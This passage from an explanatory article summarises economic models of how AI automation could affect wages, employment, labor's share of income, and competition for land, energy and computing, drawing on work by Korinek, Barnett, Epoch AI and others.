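Some economists expect people to do best if AI is extremely good at some tasks and poor at others. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes this case on the assumption that progress stays uneven. Suppose renovating a house takes $50,000 of design and paperwork and $50,000 of building work. If AI makes the design and paperwork almost free, more people can afford to renovate, and builders can charge more. But builders gain less if many former designers become builders.

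In Korinek and Suh's model, with the parameters they use, whether wages keep rising in this way depends on what share of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none; wages fall to what a machine earns |

The exact thresholds mean little because the parameters imply an economy that can grow 18 percent a year. The more informative result is that faster automation helps workers up to a point, then hurts them because investment can't keep up. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

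How easily AI can replace people is the main unknown. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that AI raises wages unless AI and labor are closer substitutes than past estimates suggest. Those estimates may be a poor guide to AI that can do whole jobs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers from the same 27 observations on whether AI labs can substitute computing for researchers. In one specification they readily can, with an elasticity of 2.6, but the elasticity is about zero in the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments.

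### When AI competes with people for land and energy

The argument that wages will be low is stronger if an essential input can't grow. In Korinek and Suh's slow scenario, giving a fixed resource such as minerals a 10 percent share of income makes wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, people earn only what machines do, even though there is always some work that machines can't do.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, makes the argument with a standard formula for total output:

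Y = A L^a K^b N^c

L is labor, including AGIs that can do any job, K is capital, N is land or another fixed resource, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is aY/L. The table uses illustrative exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and assumes no technical progress.

| AGI multiplies labor by | Wage if capital is fixed | Wage if capital grows equally | Land an hour's pay can rent, if capital grows equally |
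|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −60% | −21% | −90% |
| 1,000 | −94% | −50% | −99.9% |

If investment keeps up, wages fall slowly when measured in ordinary goods but drastically when measured in land, because rents rise as wages fall. Whether people could live on their wages would depend largely on how much land and energy it took to feed and house them.

Barnett expects innovation to offset these pressures for many years, then to slow as technology approaches physical limits. An AGI might also need less energy than a person to do the same work, so employers could pay less than it costs to keep a person alive. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The long-run argument holds if AGI can do every job, its numbers keep growing and no substitute for land or energy is found. The 20-year estimate requires much stronger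 assumptions, because growth in AGI would have to outpace both investment and innovation within that time.

A rise in the cost of AI labor can hurt people if scarce energy causes it. The accepted task in the example uses about 4.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a worker who does one such task an hour for 1,800 hours a year would be competing with AI that uses about 7,500 kilowatt-hours. If the price of electricity rose 20-fold, from 8 cents to $1.60 per kilowatt-hour, the wage ceiling would rise by about $6.30 an hour, and the worker could earn at most $11,400 more a year. But a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $15,200 more for electricity, even before food and other goods became more expensive. Workers gain from expensive energy only if the AI that would replace them uses more energy than they do, and AI is getting more efficient.

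Smith recognizes this danger and compares it to the fate of horses, which lost out when cars made better use of city land and people's time. In the introduction to his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he called for laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. A shortage of AI chips is much less harmful because people don't need high-bandwidth memory to survive, although it does make phones and laptops more expensive. Electricity is only about 3 percent of a $5 chip-hour, so the scarcity of 2026 was mostly a shortage of chips, the less harmful kind.

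### Wages, employment and the share of income

Hourly pay, the number of people employed, and workers' share of total income are all measures of human economic relevance, but they can move in different directions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates all three for the United States in 2030. The paper, published by the Anthropic Institute, doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. Its "cognitive" occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs. The table shows GDP and wages relative to a path without AI.

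| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by almost 10 percent, but so many people are out of work that total labor income barely changes. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises 81 percent. The large gain outside cognitive work supports the idea that AI raises the value of the work it can't do, but the model assumes no rapid progress in robotics before 2030.

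Whether workers lose mainly pay or mainly jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust freely, they fall 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If they adjust very slowly, they end up 2.8 percent higher, but unemployment among these workers reaches 24 percent. Looking only at wages could therefore make the second case seem good for workers.

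People can also live well on low wages if they have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse while most people become much better off, partly through investments. But people would be better off only if they owned enough assets or received a share of other people's gains. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI would take transfers equal to about 9 percent of GDP, or about as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together. They note that governments have mostly failed to compensate workers for past losses, such as those from Chinese imports.

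### How forecasts change with the supply of computing

In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), investment in computing automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more computing. The model projects economic growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year while automation is under way. Epoch AI attributes such explosive growth to an economy's ability to add AI workers much faster than human ones.

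The supply of computing affects the timing most. *GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive, and users can set hardware and algorithms to improve more slowly. Even with modest returns to research on both, the simulated world has enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades. But the model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at any job. At the default settings, simulated investment in AI development immediately reaches almost $20 trillion a year, about 100 times what buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* criticized another default result, 23 percent growth in the world economy in 2027. Epoch AI says the outputs are not its forecasts.

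In Esposito and Zhang's smaller experiment, consumption still rises when the supply curve for computing is steep, but by less. After 15 years it is 8.0 percent higher if the supply elasticity is 4, and 5.7 percent higher if it is 0.25. The informal model in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* includes a scenario in which employment is down 28 percent in 2030 even though computing isn't scarce. In that scenario, pay falls for simple work and rises for harder work.

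Korinek and colleagues find that whether the average wage rises at all can depend on how elastic the supply of capital is. They vary this elasticity for all capital, which includes buildings and other equipment as well as computing.

| Supply elasticity of capital | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario | Labor's share, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41% |
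| 3 (baseline) | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45% |
| 6 | +3.7% | +18.3% | 47% |
| unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49% |

Scarce computing raises the wage ceiling for a given kind of work because it raises the cost of replacing a worker. The table covers the whole economy, where scarce capital lowers the average wage. Its owners take more of the gains from automation, workers have less equipment to work with, and the goods workers buy don't fall in price as much. A worker whose job AI threatens directly may therefore benefit from a chip shortage even though it lowers the average wage.

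The size of the saving on each task matters too. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate elasticity above which AI raises the average wage:

ε* = [s_K − σ + ψ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))] / s_L

Here s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labor, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. ψ is the share of AI use that replaces people instead of assisting them, ρ is the number of new human tasks per automated one, and a is the saving on each task, in logarithms. In the substantial scenario, AI makes each task it does 36 percent cheaper, and the threshold is about 1.3. If the saving were only 18 percent, the threshold would be about 3.9, above the baseline elasticity of 3, so the average wage would fall. AI that is only slightly cheaper than people can be worse for average pay than AI that is much cheaper, because it takes over as many tasks but adds less to what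 the economy can produce.
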